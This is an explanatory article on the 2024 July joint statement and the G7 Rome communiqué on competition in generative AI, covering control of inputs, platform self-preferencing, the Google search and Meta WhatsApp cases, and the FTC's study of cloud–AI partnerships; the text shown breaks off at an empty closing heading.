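# The 2024 joint statements by competition authorities on generative AI

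## What the two statements are and how they came about

In 2024 competition authorities in North America, Europe and Japan issued two joint statements on generative AI, artificial intelligence that produces text, images, code and other content on request. The authorities feared that a few large technology companies could dominate the new markets, and set out principles they thought would keep those markets open. Neither statement is a law or a decision against any company.

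The July statement, *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products*, came out on 23 July 2024. Four people signed it: Lina Khan, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Jonathan Kanter, the assistant attorney general who ran the Antitrust Division of the US Department of Justice (DOJ); Sarah Cardell, chief executive of the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA); and Margrethe Vestager, the European Commission's executive vice-president and competition commissioner. Foundation models are large AI models that a developer trains on broad data and that people can adapt to many uses. The models behind ChatGPT are the best-known example.

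The Rome communiqué, formally the Digital Competition Communiqué, followed on 4 October 2024. The competition authorities and policymakers of the G7 adopted it at the end of a two-day summit. The G7 is a forum of seven rich democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) in which the European Commission also takes part. The Italian Competition Authority (AGCM) hosted the closed-door meeting at its headquarters, with 35 delegates attending, as it reported in *G7 Competition*.

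Canada's Competition Bureau (2024) lists nine competition authorities in the group, since the United States has two. The list includes all four authorities that issued the July statement, so the Rome communiqué added five, those of Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan. It also brought in governments, which is probably why it is broader, since ministries can propose new rules and spend public money and competition authorities mostly can't.

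### Competition authorities and the AI stack

A competition authority is a public body that enforces the law against firms that restrict competition. Much of its work concerns market power, which is a firm's ability to raise prices or worsen its terms without losing so much business that the change becomes unprofitable.

When competition authorities police conduct, they investigate what firms have done in the market, such as rivals agreeing on prices or a dominant firm shutting out a competitor. The authority has to show that someone broke the law, and by the time it has done so the competitor may be gone. In merger review, the authority doesn't need to show wrongdoing. It assesses whether a deal would harm competition, often before the deal closes, and can block it or attach conditions (in the United States it generally has to persuade a court). A deal that stops short of a takeover may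 escape merger review, which is one reason partnerships have their own heading in the July statement.

Some jurisdictions have also added rules that bind the largest digital platforms in advance, without a case about past behaviour. Lawyers call this *ex ante* regulation, as opposed to *ex post* enforcement. The EU has its Digital Markets Act, and a British bill with a similar purpose was before Parliament in the spring of 2024. Several authorities also protect consumers from deception. Among the July signatories, these are the CMA, the DOJ and the FTC, and only they made the statement's main pledge on consumer protection.

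The authorities often speak of the "AI stack", the layers of supply from computing equipment to the finished product. Specialised chips are at the bottom, and Nvidia was their leading supplier in 2024. Cloud companies fill data centres with the chips and rent out the capacity. Developers combine that capacity with data and scarce expert staff to train a foundation model. They then release the model, often through a cloud company's catalogue, and somebody builds it into a search engine, a phone or an office program.

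The same companies are active on several layers. In *Opening remarks at the American Bar Association (ABA) Chair's Showcase on AI*, Cardell showed a chart of five firms' presence across nine activities, from computing capacity and data up to social media and PC software. Google appears in eight of the nine, Microsoft in seven, Amazon in four, and Apple and Meta in three each. All five develop foundation models. The CMA called the chart illustrative, and it shows only where firms are active, which does not necessarily mean they have market power there.

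### Where the July statement came from

Three of the four July signatories had been meeting on technology for more than two years. Vestager, Khan and Kanter launched a standing forum in Washington on 7 December 2021. The *EU-U.S. Joint Technology Competition Policy Dialogue Inaugural Joint Statement* (2021) set out a legally non-binding arrangement for high-level meetings and regular staff discussions, with the aim of "coordinating as much as possible on policy and enforcement". The EU and US had had a formal agreement to cooperate on competition cases since 1991, but the three leaders thought digital markets called for more because investigators now routinely had to deal with network effects (a service gaining value as more people use it), huge stores of data and interoperability.

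AI was on their agenda by the dialogue's fourth meeting, in April 2024. In the Department of Justice's press release on that meeting, Kanter linked the spread of AI to the threat from "dominant digital gatekeepers", and Vestager said it was essential to anticipate the challenges of AI and cloud computing. The three also discussed how to keep merger control suited to digital markets.

Britain was not part of that dialogue, but the CMA brought the most developed analysis of the subject. The UK government had asked its regulators in March 2023 to think about how to support AI development. The timeline in the CMA's *AI Foundation Models* (2023) shows that the CMA opened a review that May and published its first report in September. The report proposed seven principles: accountability, access, diversity, choice, flexibility, fair dealing and transparency. By April 2024 there were six. *The UK's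 CMA and AI Foundation Models*, a law-firm summary on JD Supra, explains that flexibility, the freedom to switch between models or use several, had been merged into choice.

In its April update, *AI Foundation Models* (2024), the CMA also warned of three linked risks: that firms controlling critical inputs might restrict access to them, that powerful incumbents might use their existing consumer and business markets to distort choice, and that partnerships "involving key players" might reinforce market power. The July statement lists the same three risks in the same order and repeats the words "involving key players" in its third heading. The similarity suggests that the drafters worked from the CMA's paper. When the CMA announced the statement, it described it as the latest step in its own work on foundation models.

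Regret about the past also played a part. On the day the update appeared, Cardell told her American audience that competition authorities could almost certainly have reacted faster to the rise of the big digital platforms. She said the CMA had begun its AI work out of curiosity and now had "real concerns". The four July signatories likewise wrote that they had learned from digital markets and wanted to act before any harm became entrenched or irreversible.

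### The road to Rome

The G7 meetings on competition date from 2019, when France proposed them during its presidency, according to the French Autorité de la concurrence (2024). That June, the authorities agreed a "Common Understanding" on the digital economy. The G7 Research Group's list, *G7 Competition Authorities and Policymakers' Meetings*, includes later meetings in November 2021, in Berlin in October 2022 and in Tokyo in November 2023.

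The G7 took up generative AI in Tokyo, in its *Digital Competition Communiqué* (2023). This is a general text on digital markets that also mentions blockchain and the metaverse, but four of its eighteen paragraphs are specifically about AI. The delegates named data, skilled staff and computing power as key inputs. They warned that incumbents might use bundling, tying, exclusive dealing or self-preferencing against rivals, that acquisitions and partnerships could make this easier, and that pricing tools could facilitate collusion. They also insisted that existing competition law applied to AI. Most of the ideas in the 2024 texts were therefore written down eight months before the July statement. The Tokyo delegates said they needed further discussion, and planned a summit under Italy's presidency the next year.

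G7 industry and technology ministers backed that plan when they met in Verona and Trento on 14 and 15 March 2024. The G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2024) called on competition authorities to follow the AI industry and prevent adverse effects "at an early stage", and supported a Rome summit with a particular focus on AI.

The AGCM meanwhile set up a working group on AI, in which the G7 competition authorities discussed generative AI and algorithms during 2024. It summarised those talks in a discussion paper, which formed the basis of the summit's first day, on monitoring and enforcement. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a research and policy body of mostly rich countries, wrote a separate note for the second day, on policy and regulation. The note covered how *ex ante* rules and ordinary competition law work together against the market power of large platforms.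 *G7 competition summit in Rome* (2024), from the German competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, adds that the OECD drew on its earlier G7 publications. The analysis of AI markets therefore came from enforcers, while the material on regulation came from a longer-running debate about platforms in general.

### How the texts compare

The July statement opens with shared aims and a caveat that each authority's decisions "will always remain sovereign and independent". It then calls generative AI a technological inflection point, sets out its three risks and three principles, and closes with short passages on algorithms and on consumers. The Rome communiqué starts with market conditions and risks to competition, followed by wider risks such as those to copyright and privacy. It then gives six principles before discussing the role of authorities and policymakers and international cooperation.

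| | July statement | Rome communiqué |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 23 July 2024 | 4 October 2024 |
| Adopted by | Heads of the FTC, the DOJ Antitrust Division, the CMA and the European Commission's competition portfolio | Competition authorities and policymakers of the G7 countries and the European Commission |
| Key inputs | Chips, computing capacity, data, skilled staff | The same, plus energy |
| Main risks to competition | Concentrated control of key inputs; entrenching or extending market power; arrangements between key players | The same concerns, with self-preferencing, tying and the hiring of rivals' staff named as well |
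| Algorithms and prices | Collusion; unfair price discrimination | Collusion; surveillance pricing |
| Creators | Monopsony power over people who sell content | Copyright and the incentive for human innovation |
| Consumers | Deception, misuse of data, disclosure of AI use | Consumer protection, privacy, data protection |
| Principles | Fair dealing; interoperability; choice | Fair competition; market entry and opportunity; consumer choice and interests; interoperability; innovation; transparency and accountability |
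| Further measures | None beyond existing powers | Remedies, AI-specific regulation, public computing capacity |

Monopsony power is market power held by a buyer, here an AI company that buys the work of writers or artists who have few other customers. Surveillance pricing is when a seller uses what it knows about individuals to set the price it shows each of them. Remedies are measures to restore competition after an authority has found a problem. Public computing capacity is computing power that governments provide or fund so that developers depend less on the big cloud companies.

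Tying and self-preferencing, both in the right-hand column, were not new. The Tokyo text had included them, but the July statement replaced them with the vaguer phrase "exclusionary tactics".

### The principles

Under the principle of fair dealing, which became "fair competition" in Rome, firms with market power should not shut out rivals by means other than a better product. The CMA's version is the most concrete and rules out anti-competitive bundling, tying and self-preferencing. Bundling is selling two products as a package, and tying is making customers take one product in order to get another. A company that runs a platform engages in self-preferencing when it favours its own products there over a competitor's.

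Interoperability is the ability of products from different makers to work together. For example, a business might plug a rival's model into its office software, or move its data to another cloud without rebuilding everything. In both statements, the authorities warn that they will closely scrutinise any claim that interoperability requires sacrifices of privacy or security, though they do not reject such claims outright. The claims can be true, since every connection between systems is also a possible way in for attackers, but a dominant firm has a commercial reason to exaggerate the danger.

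The July signatories used "choice" broadly. It covered lock-in, where customers stay with a supplier because leaving is too expensive, and investments and partnerships that might give an incumbent undue influence over a newcomer. They also applied it to creators, who should have several possible buyers for their work. The Competition Bureau's summary of the Rome principles instead emphasizes clear and correct information for consumers.

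The other three principles appear only in the Rome communiqué. Market entry and opportunity means making it easier for new companies to enter, and is close to the CMA's earlier principle of access to key inputs. Innovation means conditions that favour new ideas, technologies and business models. Transparency and accountability means making AI companies answerable for what they do. In the CMA's earlier wording, users should know a model's risks and limitations, and developers and deployers should answer for its outputs. The July statement had dropped access, transparency and accountability as headings, so on this point the G7 moved back towards the CMA's list.

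### What the July statement leaves undefined

The July signatories defined neither generative AI nor the markets they had in mind. In a note published on JD Supra, a law firm listed this among the main points for companies, because it left them unsure which businesses and what conduct the statement covered. The lawyers advised companies to ask whether an authority could plausibly treat their market as an AI market. Many businesses could fall into that group, since the statement's title includes "AI products" and one passage goes "beyond generative AI". The lawyers also thought authorities might scrutinize deals even where the parties did not compete with each other or hold a large market share.

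This also matters because authorities usually assess market power within a particular market, so how they define that market can decide whether they conclude that a company has it. A company with a small share of all software may have a very large share of AI coding tools.

The criticism is accurate, but it would matter more if the statement were a statute. The signatories created no new offence, and they said that competition questions in AI "will be fact-specific", which leaves boundaries to be drawn case by case. A definition fixed in July 2024 might also have become outdated quickly. How much the missing definition matters depends on how one understands the statement's purpose. Squire Patton Boggs' *EU, UK and US Competition Agencies Issue Joint Statement on AI Risks* (2024) describes a shift from *ex post* enforcement to a new *ex ante* use of competition law. If companies are supposed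 to change their behaviour before anyone brings a case, they need to know whether the statement is addressed to them. But the *ex ante* reading seems too strong, because the signatories wanted to act early with their "available powers", and the July statement gave them no others.

Morgan Lewis' *Global Regulators Issue Joint Statement on Competition in the Generative AI Sector* (2024) raises a difficulty that may be more practical. It describes the joint statement as too general to settle important substantive questions, and notes that nobody yet knew how American courts, as distinct from the agencies, would treat these theories of harm in a contested case.

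## How control of inputs and existing platforms could limit competition

The first two risks in the July statement concern building AI models and getting them to users. A company that controls chips or computing capacity can make it harder for a rival to build a model, while one that controls a phone's operating system or a messaging service can make it harder for a rival to find users, even if its model is good.

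### Who supplies the inputs

Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, designs its chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the three largest cloud companies. Google also designs AI chips, and its Gemini models compete with models made by some of its cloud customers.

Data and staff are more dispersed. Many developers can collect text from the public web, but only the company that runs a search engine or an office program has records of how people use it. Few engineers have trained the largest models, and the richest companies can outbid everyone else to hire them. The Rome communiqué added energy to the list of inputs, and the French competition authority examined it in a December 2025 study. According to Mondaq's *French Competition Authority's new thinking*, access to energy is a key parameter of competition between AI providers.

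A supplier that doesn't build models may charge a lot, but it has little reason to shut a developer out, because it earns more by selling more. That incentive changes once the supplier has its own model. It could refuse to serve a rival, put the rival last in line for new chips, or raise the price until the rival's product is no longer worth selling. Delay can do a lot of damage in AI, since a model released six months late may have to compete with a better generation of models.

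High fixed costs favour the developer that grows large first. Suppose two developers each spend $1 billion on training. The one with 100 million paying users has to recover $10 from each, while the one with 10 million has to recover $100. Data can add to the advantage, because a popular product generates more records of what users ask for and which answers satisfy them. The developer uses these records to improve the product, which attracts more users.

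Fixed costs give an early leader less of an advantage over other developers in AI than in search or ordinary software, where one more user costs almost nothing. The French competition authority found in its 2026 opinion on AI agents, summarised in *AI agents*, that inference (running a trained model to answer requests) costs substantially more in total than training, and that this cost rises with use. A developer with ten times as many users therefore has a much larger computing bill. The cost of inference also makes all developers more dependent on whoever owns the data centres.

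### When refusing a rival pays

A cloud company would gain by turning a rival developer away if enough of the rival's business moved to the cloud company's own model. In an illustrative example, the company earns a margin of 30 from serving the rival and would earn 80 from its own model if all of the rival's business moved to it. Refusing to serve the rival therefore breaks even if 37.5% of the business moves (30 divided by 80). If a quarter moves, the company gains 20 but loses the margin of 30, leaving it 10 worse off. If half moves, it gains 40 and is 10 better off.

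This calculation leaves out rival cloud providers, which are often the most important factor. If the developer can rent similar capacity elsewhere, it keeps its customers, and the cloud company loses 30 without gaining anything. Refusing to supply a competitor may also hurt the cloud company's reputation and lead other customers to leave.

Other omitted factors make refusal more attractive. When computing capacity is scarce, the cloud company can sell the capacity the rival would have used to another customer. If it recovers 20 of the lost 30, refusal becomes profitable once 12.5% of the rival's business moves. The gains may also grow later, if the rival leaves the market and the cloud company can charge more for its own model. The company could also keep serving the rival at a higher price or a slower speed, which might drive away some of the rival's customers while the rival continues to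 pay.

Refusing to supply a competitor can be profitable without being illegal. American courts are reluctant to make companies deal with their competitors, and in its 2004 *Trinko* ruling the Supreme Court warned courts against imposing a duty to deal that they can't explain or supervise. Foreclosure is also hard to distinguish from an ordinary shortage, in which every developer waits for chips.

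### How platforms steer users

The owner of an existing platform can favour its own AI by making it the default, which is the option people get if they don't choose. An example is the assistant that opens when someone holds down a button on a phone. Many users never change the default, so a competitor has to offer a large enough improvement to make them look for an alternative.

Tying makes one product a contractual condition of getting another. A company might license its app store to phone makers only if they also install its assistant, or sell its office software only with its AI included. In self-preferencing, a company favors its own product on its platform, so a rival's product may be available but work less well. For example, the owner of an operating system could let its own assistant read the calendar and send messages but limit other assistants to answering questions.

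Such integration can benefit users, since an assistant that already has access to a person's documents is more convenient than one that needs them uploaded. A company that invests in the integration will also want to profit from it. Authorities therefore have to determine whether a product succeeds because it is better or because its owner has put competing products at a disadvantage.

### The search judgment against Google

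The Justice Department's search case against Google is the most detailed test so far. Google handled about 90% of US search queries for years, according to the department's *Department of Justice Wins Significant Remedies Against Google*. It paid to be the default search engine on billions of devices, and many of the contracts prohibited preinstalling a competitor. Google's monopoly profits then helped pay for more of these deals. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and search text advertising.

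The government had sued in 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out, so the finding of illegality did not concern generative AI. By the time the court considered remedies, chatbots were answering many of the questions people used to type into a search engine. Google objected that AI products lay outside the markets in the case. Mehta disagreed. His *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) for the US District Court for the District of Columbia described the remedies as being as much about stopping Google's dominance in search from carrying over into generative AI as about promoting competition among search engines.

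This closely resembles the July statement's second risk, and it partly resolves the doubt about how American courts would treat such theories. A court accepted the danger as a reason to restrict Google, which had already broken the law, but did not hold that Google had violated the law in AI.

The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), dated 5 December 2025, restricts tying, exclusive deals and paid placement:

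- Google may not make a licence for its app store, Google Play, depend on a phone maker installing or displaying Gemini.
- It may not pay device makers or carriers to keep out a competitor's AI product.
- Payment for placing Gemini in one position or on one device may not depend on placing it in another.
- Contracts that pay for placing Search or Gemini must end within a year.

The judgment covers AI products only if answering questions on a wide variety of topics is one of their principal functions. The plaintiffs wanted a much broader definition, which Mehta rejected because it would have covered AI features in Google Photos, Gmail and Drive. AI inside office software, one of the July signatories' concerns, is therefore largely outside the judgment.

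Google must also share data from its search index, and the user data behind its GLUE and RankEmbed search models, with "qualified competitors", which can include AI companies. These orders target the data feedback loop. Competitors may use the data to run a search engine or an AI product. They can also buy Google's search results for up to 40% of their US queries in the first year, and for a falling share after that. Google does not have to share its algorithms or trained models. Badini (2025) explains in *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* that competitors may not train language models on the search results they buy, and describes the whole arrangement as a six-year framework.

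Mehta let Google keep paying for non-exclusive placement of its search engine and Gemini. Google's default deals were worth more than $26 billion a year, according to PBS's *Judge orders search shakeup in Google monopoly case*. MediaPost's *Google AI Created Unknowns In Judge's Search Remedies* reported that Mehta thought banning the payments might harm partners such as Apple. Annual contracts give competitors a regular chance to bid, but a newcomer would still have to outbid one of the richest companies in the world.

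The remedies took effect on 3 February 2026, but implementation has been slow. In May, Google still did not have to provide any data because nobody had settled the licence terms, the privacy safeguards or the criteria for recipients, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026). In October, Google complained to the trial court that the enforcers' proposals went beyond the court's order (Law360, *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

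Google and the enforcers have both appealed in the search case. Google argues that it won its position through competition on the merits. The enforcers want the appeals court to stop Google from sharing search advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reported that the two sides jointly asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026. The court had not scheduled one when the government filed its final brief on 21 October.

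### AI assistants on WhatsApp

Meta owns WhatsApp and makes an AI assistant, Meta AI. Other AI companies had been reaching WhatsApp users through an interface that Meta offers to businesses. On 15 October 2025, Meta introduced terms that banned general-purpose assistants from that interface, which left only Meta AI.

The Italian Competition Authority (AGCM) acted first. In July 2025 it began investigating whether Meta was abusing a dominant position by building Meta AI into WhatsApp and giving it more prominence than competing services. It widened the case in November to cover the new terms, and in December it ordered Meta to suspend them, citing the risk of "serious and irreparable harm to competition" while the investigation continued (*A576*, 2025).

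The European Commission opened its own investigation that December. In March 2026 Meta let competitors back in for a fee, but the Commission regarded the fee as equivalent in practice to the ban. On 9 June it ordered Meta to restore free access on the old terms within five working days (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). This was only the second time it had imposed interim measures under the current EU procedural rules, after a 2019 decision against the chipmaker Broadcom.

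Meta called the Italian order groundless and argued that chatbots put pressure on systems it had not designed for them, according to ANSA (2025). It also denied that WhatsApp was an app store and said AI companies had other ways to reach customers. After the European order, it complained that OpenAI and other very large companies would get free use of a product that European businesses pay for, according to Chan (2026) in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*.

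The last complaint has some merit. OpenAI is a leader in AI assistants and Meta is not, so one could see Meta as a challenger using the advantage it has. But the ban applied equally to start-ups with no large audience of their own, and the Commission was concerned about smaller companies and new entrants. In its full decision, published in October, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments about technical pressure, the fee and whether competitors needed WhatsApp, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

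Neither authority had announced a final finding by early December 2026. To issue an interim order, an authority needs to find only an infringement "at first sight" and an urgent risk of serious harm. The European order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029 at the latest, and Meta said it would appeal. The Italian investigation was due to run until 31 December 2026, according to PPC Land's *Italy opens antitrust probe into Meta over WhatsApp AI chatbot exclusion*. The orders show that authorities can act within months when they fear that a final decision would come too late, as the July signatories had said they wanted to.

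### AI agents as gateways

In its opinion of 17 July 2026, France's Autorité de la concurrence considers what might happen if assistants become platforms themselves. An AI agent plans and carries out tasks for its user, such as comparing products and, eventually, buying one. Agents currently account for less than 5% of traffic to shopping websites, but the authority reports that their share could reach 20 to 25% by 2030.

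It found that starting an agent business is easier than expanding one. A newcomer can build on someone else's model but then has to find users, while established companies can put their agents into the browsers, phones and messaging services people already have. Switching is another obstacle, because an agent that remembers a user's past requests becomes more useful over time, and the user loses that history by moving to a competitor.

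The developer of a successful agent could then decide which shops' offers appear and how many, much as a search engine's operator does with websites, and might favour its own services or its advertisers. Shops could end up depending on the agent for customers while no longer seeing how those customers behave. Agents also need common technical standards for dealing with other services, and a dominant company that controlled those standards could write them to its own advantage.

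The authority recommended making full use of existing law before adding new rules. It also called for open standards and for users to be able to move their data to another agent. It suggested that the Commission consider whether the marketplaces through which cloud companies distribute AI models should come under the Digital Markets Act. In its opinion, the authority forecast risks and did not accuse any company of breaking the law. Agents that complete purchases were not yet available in France when the authority published the opinion.

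### Were the risks overstated?

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84% of the global market for AI agents in May 2026, according to the Autorité de la concurrence's *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026). The market is very concentrated, but OpenAI and Anthropic started without a search engine, an operating system or an office suite, and they are ahead of Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, which had far more existing customers to steer toward their own agents. This suggests that control of existing platforms did not decide the outcome.

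Other evidence suggests that the authorities worried too much. The French authority found that models are becoming more alike in performance, which makes it harder for any developer to charge a large premium. Developers have cut the price of using a model of a given quality many times since 2023. Anyone can also download the trained parameters of open-weight models and run them on computers of their choice. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released an open-weight model in January 2025 that came close to the best American models of the time on reasoning tests. Several cloud companies now offer open models, so a business that wants to build an agent doesn't need permission from a leading developer.

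Generative AI has created competition in search, a market that had long lacked it. Mehta observed that no existing rival had taken share from Google and no new one had entered. But he thought AI companies were better placed to challenge Google than any traditional search company had been in decades, according to FGS Global's *Antitrust alert judge's remedies decision in Google search*.

AI developers can compete with one another even when a few firms control the inputs they all need. If ten developers bid for the same chips, competition between them may lower prices for users while letting the chip supplier charge more. An open-weight model is free to download, but somebody still has to pay for the computers that run it. Agents also complete tasks in several steps, so their computing costs significantly more than a simple chatbot's, and the total bill may not fall even if the price per step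 does.

The 84% figure for the agents market doesn't measure concentration in chips or cloud computing, so it also can't show whether control of inputs limits competition. Nor can the Google and WhatsApp cases, which concern access to users and don't involve a supplier withholding chips or capacity from a developer. On this evidence, the authorities' second risk, from existing platforms, looks well founded, at least as a description of what platform owners try to do. The first risk, from control of inputs, is plausible, and the arithmetic shows when a supplier would profit from refusing to supply a developer, but these cases provide no example of it.

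### Creators, pricing algorithms and consumers

In July, the European Commission, CMA, DOJ and FTC were also concerned about monopsony power over creators. If only one or two AI companies are buying creators' work, they can hold down the price, and some work may never be made because it no longer pays. The authorities described this as a threat to the free flow of information.

Monopsony power is only part of the creators' problem. If the law allows AI companies to train on published work without permission, they can pay nothing even if there are many of them. Copyright therefore determines whether there is much of a market for competition law to protect, and the Rome communiqué's emphasis on copyright seems to address the main dispute more directly.

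Algorithms can enable collusion in two ways. Competitors might give confidential information to the same pricing software, which then recommends higher prices to all of them. This is an old offence carried out through a new kind of intermediary. Alternatively, each company might use its own program, and the programs might separately learn that undercutting a competitor only provokes a price war. Prices then stay high without any agreement, which is hard to prosecute because cartel law generally requires an agreement or some contact between competitors. Respondents to the French inquiry also raised the possibility that AI agents could collude if they came to take part in price negotiations.

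Surveillance pricing may let some customers buy a product they could not afford at the standard price. But a seller can also use it to charge more to people who are unlikely to leave, or to offer discounts only to a competitor's customers. Selective discounts make it cheaper to drive the competitor out of the market, because the seller doesn't have to lower its price for everyone else.

The consumer risks in the July statement include deception and the unfair use of personal data to train models. The signatories also thought people should know, where relevant, when a product they use or buy relies on AI. They also warned about the use of business customers' data, which is closer to competition law. A company may give an AI service its price lists, plans or source code. If the supplier trains a model on them, the information could reach the company's competitors, which may include the supplier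 itself.

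## Partnerships between large technology firms and AI developers

Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent computing capacity to AI developers, compete with them for customers, and have invested billions of dollars in them. In the July statement, the European Commission, CMA, DOJ and FTC said that such partnerships may do no harm, but that major firms could use them to "undermine or coopt competitive threats" and steer markets in their favour. An incumbent co-opts a threat when it gives a potential competitor a stake in the incumbent's success. For example, a chatbot that might have drawn people away from a search engine becomes one of the search engine's features.

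The signatories also promised to check that deals between incumbents and newcomers were not "sidestepping merger enforcement". In Rome the G7 delegates warned more specifically that alliances and the hiring of a competitor's key staff might escape merger review while giving a firm much of what a takeover would. A few days earlier Vestager had spoken of "predatory hiring of talent", according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Key takeaways from the G7 competition summit on artificial intelligence*. Microsoft, Amazon and Google had each made such a deal between March and August 2024, hiring the leaders of an AI start-up (Inflection, Adept and Character.AI, respectively) and licensing its technology without buying the company.

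### The FTC's study

Most of what the public knows about the partnership contracts comes from the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The agency's technology staff studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic. The FTC noted in a blog post that the three investors had put in more than $20 billion. Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion of this, Amazon $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion.

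Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency order companies to supply information without accusing them of anything. In January 2024 it ordered all five companies to hand over their contracts, their reasons for the deals and any analysis that senior managers had commissioned of the deals' competitive effects. It also asked for documents on exclusivity and on the companies' willingness to supply others. The staff used what they had received by September 2024, plus public information up to January 2025. They blacked out trade secrets and often left companies unnamed, so outsiders usually can't tell which cloud company wrote a quoted document.

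The staff did not try to determine whether anyone had broken the law. They listed three areas to watch: access to inputs, the cost to developers of switching cloud providers, and the flow of sensitive information to the investors.

### What the contracts contain

The investors receive equity or a claim on profits, and reportedly a share of revenue. The developer gets money to pay for training and staff. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, but even a non-voting stake can weaken competition. Suppose a cloud company receives 30% of a developer's profits, and a customer who brings in 100 a year in profit moves from the cloud company's chatbot to the developer's. If the developer makes the same profit from that customer, the cloud company loses 100 but gets 30 back. It therefore has less reason to cut its price or improve its chatbot.

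Developers promised to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud. Anthropic committed to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon and at least $3 billion with Google, the latter more than Google had invested. This "circular spending", as the FTC's staff called it, can make a stake cheaper than it looks. If a cloud company invests $4 billion, gets it all back as cloud revenue and spends $2.4 billion providing the service, the stake has cost it $2.4 billion. A venture capital fund would pay the full $4 billion. The advantage disappears if the cloud company could have sold that capacity to somebody else at full price, so it should be smaller when chips are scarce.

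The staff found documents suggesting that several of the companies saw the cloud contracts and the investments as linked, although one company had told the press that separate teams negotiated its cloud contract and decided on the investment. One cloud company put a large cloud commitment first on its list of reasons for the deal. Developers also got discounts, some significantly larger than certain advertised ones, but the staff could not say how these compared with the discounts that other large customers negotiate in private.

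Exclusivity gives a supplier the confidence to build for a single customer. Microsoft built a supercomputer solely for OpenAI, which it said in 2020 was among the five largest publicly disclosed in the world. In return, OpenAI could not seek other suppliers, and other cloud companies lost a customer big enough to justify new data centres. In one partnership, the developer effectively could not release a model through its own service before the model was available on the partner's cloud. It also could not offer a substantially better model directly than through the partner, so business customers had less reason to bypass the cloud company.

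Switching cloud providers can be slow even when the contract allows it. OpenAI agreed to move to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019, and the staff found a change in its public code suggesting that the move was still under way 17 months later. Amazon's and Google's own AI chips are available only through their clouds, so a developer that has tuned its software to those chips must also change chips when it switches providers. However, Anthropic helps design Amazon's chips, which may give it hardware better suited to its models than any it could buy elsewhere.

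Some investors can also influence developers' decisions. Microsoft had a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent until July 2024. Amazon may advise Anthropic on significant business issues, according to the CMA's *Full text decision* on that partnership. The CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision* adds that Amazon must be told of any potential change of control over Anthropic, so that it can make a counteroffer. This may discourage other companies from bidding, though a large investor has good reason to want such rights and a developer can benefit from its advice.

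Information flows in both directions. Developers get engineering help and sometimes seek data from the cloud company's products. The cloud companies learn how their partners build models and what computing they will need, which one called a "multi-year crystal ball". At least one could see figures on the customers using its partner's own service, and at least one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. In another document, a company described partnerships as a "bridge" until its own model became competitive. These quotations seem to be the study's strongest evidence, because they show cloud companies planning to use what they learned to build competing models.

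The evidence on access to inputs is weaker. The staff worried that a cloud company might reserve computing capacity or scarce engineers for its partner. One cloud company wrote in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of capacity. According to another document, the cause was steep discounts for a few large customers, which encouraged hoarding. This evidence confirms that there was a shortage and that it hurt smaller developers, but it doesn't show that a cloud company turned a developer away to protect its partner. The study therefore provides no clear case of the foreclosure that the July signatories feared.

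### Where the commissioners disagreed

All five commissioners voted to let the staff publish their report, according to the FTC's press release of 17 January 2025, but the two Republicans objected to its section on possible effects. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) agreed that Congress and the public deserved to understand the partnerships. He thought AI might be the most significant challenge to the big technology firms since they became dominant, and wanted the FTC to ensure that these firms did not weaken that challenge by controlling AI developers. This concern is very close to the third risk in the July statement.

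Ferguson, who became the FTC's chair three days later, rejected the attempt to predict the consequences. He argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions and told readers to skip the section or read it "with tremendous skepticism". He also warned that hasty regulation could stifle the technology or drive it abroad.

In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2025) valued the detail about the contracts and shared Ferguson's objections. She suggested that a future inquiry might examine whether agreements between cloud companies and developers contain terms that restrict free speech in consumer products.

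Ferguson was right that nobody can measure the effect on competitors by questioning only the partners, and the staff said much the same. But "speculation" is a harsh word for a section that quotes the companies' own documents about shortages and about learning from their partners. The disagreement was mostly over how much an agency should publish before it has a case.

### When a partnership counts as a merger

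In Britain the CMA can review a deal only if two businesses "cease to be distinct", which can happen at three levels. The lowest is material influence, the ability to affect a company's commercial policy. The next is *de facto* control, the ability to determine that policy, and the highest is a controlling interest. Moving up a level counts as a new merger. The deal must also be big enough, which in 2024 meant that the target had UK turnover above £70 million or that the deal gave the two businesses a combined share of at least 25% in supplying some product or service. The CMA normally has four months to act on a completed deal.

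A technology firm can influence an AI developer through contracts as well as shares. According to the law firm Weil, the CMA's framework for AI partnerships comes from its 2024 decision on Microsoft and the French developer Mistral, in which it found no material influence. The CMA mainly asks whether a supply or distribution deal makes the developer so dependent that the supplier can influence the developer's policy.

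The European Commission can review a deal only if a company gains lasting control, meaning decisive influence, which is a stricter test than material influence. The companies' turnover must normally also be high enough. German law covers "competitively significant influence" short of control as well. A deal worth more than €400 million can be reviewed in Germany even if the target has little turnover, but the target must have substantial operations there.

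### How the authorities ruled

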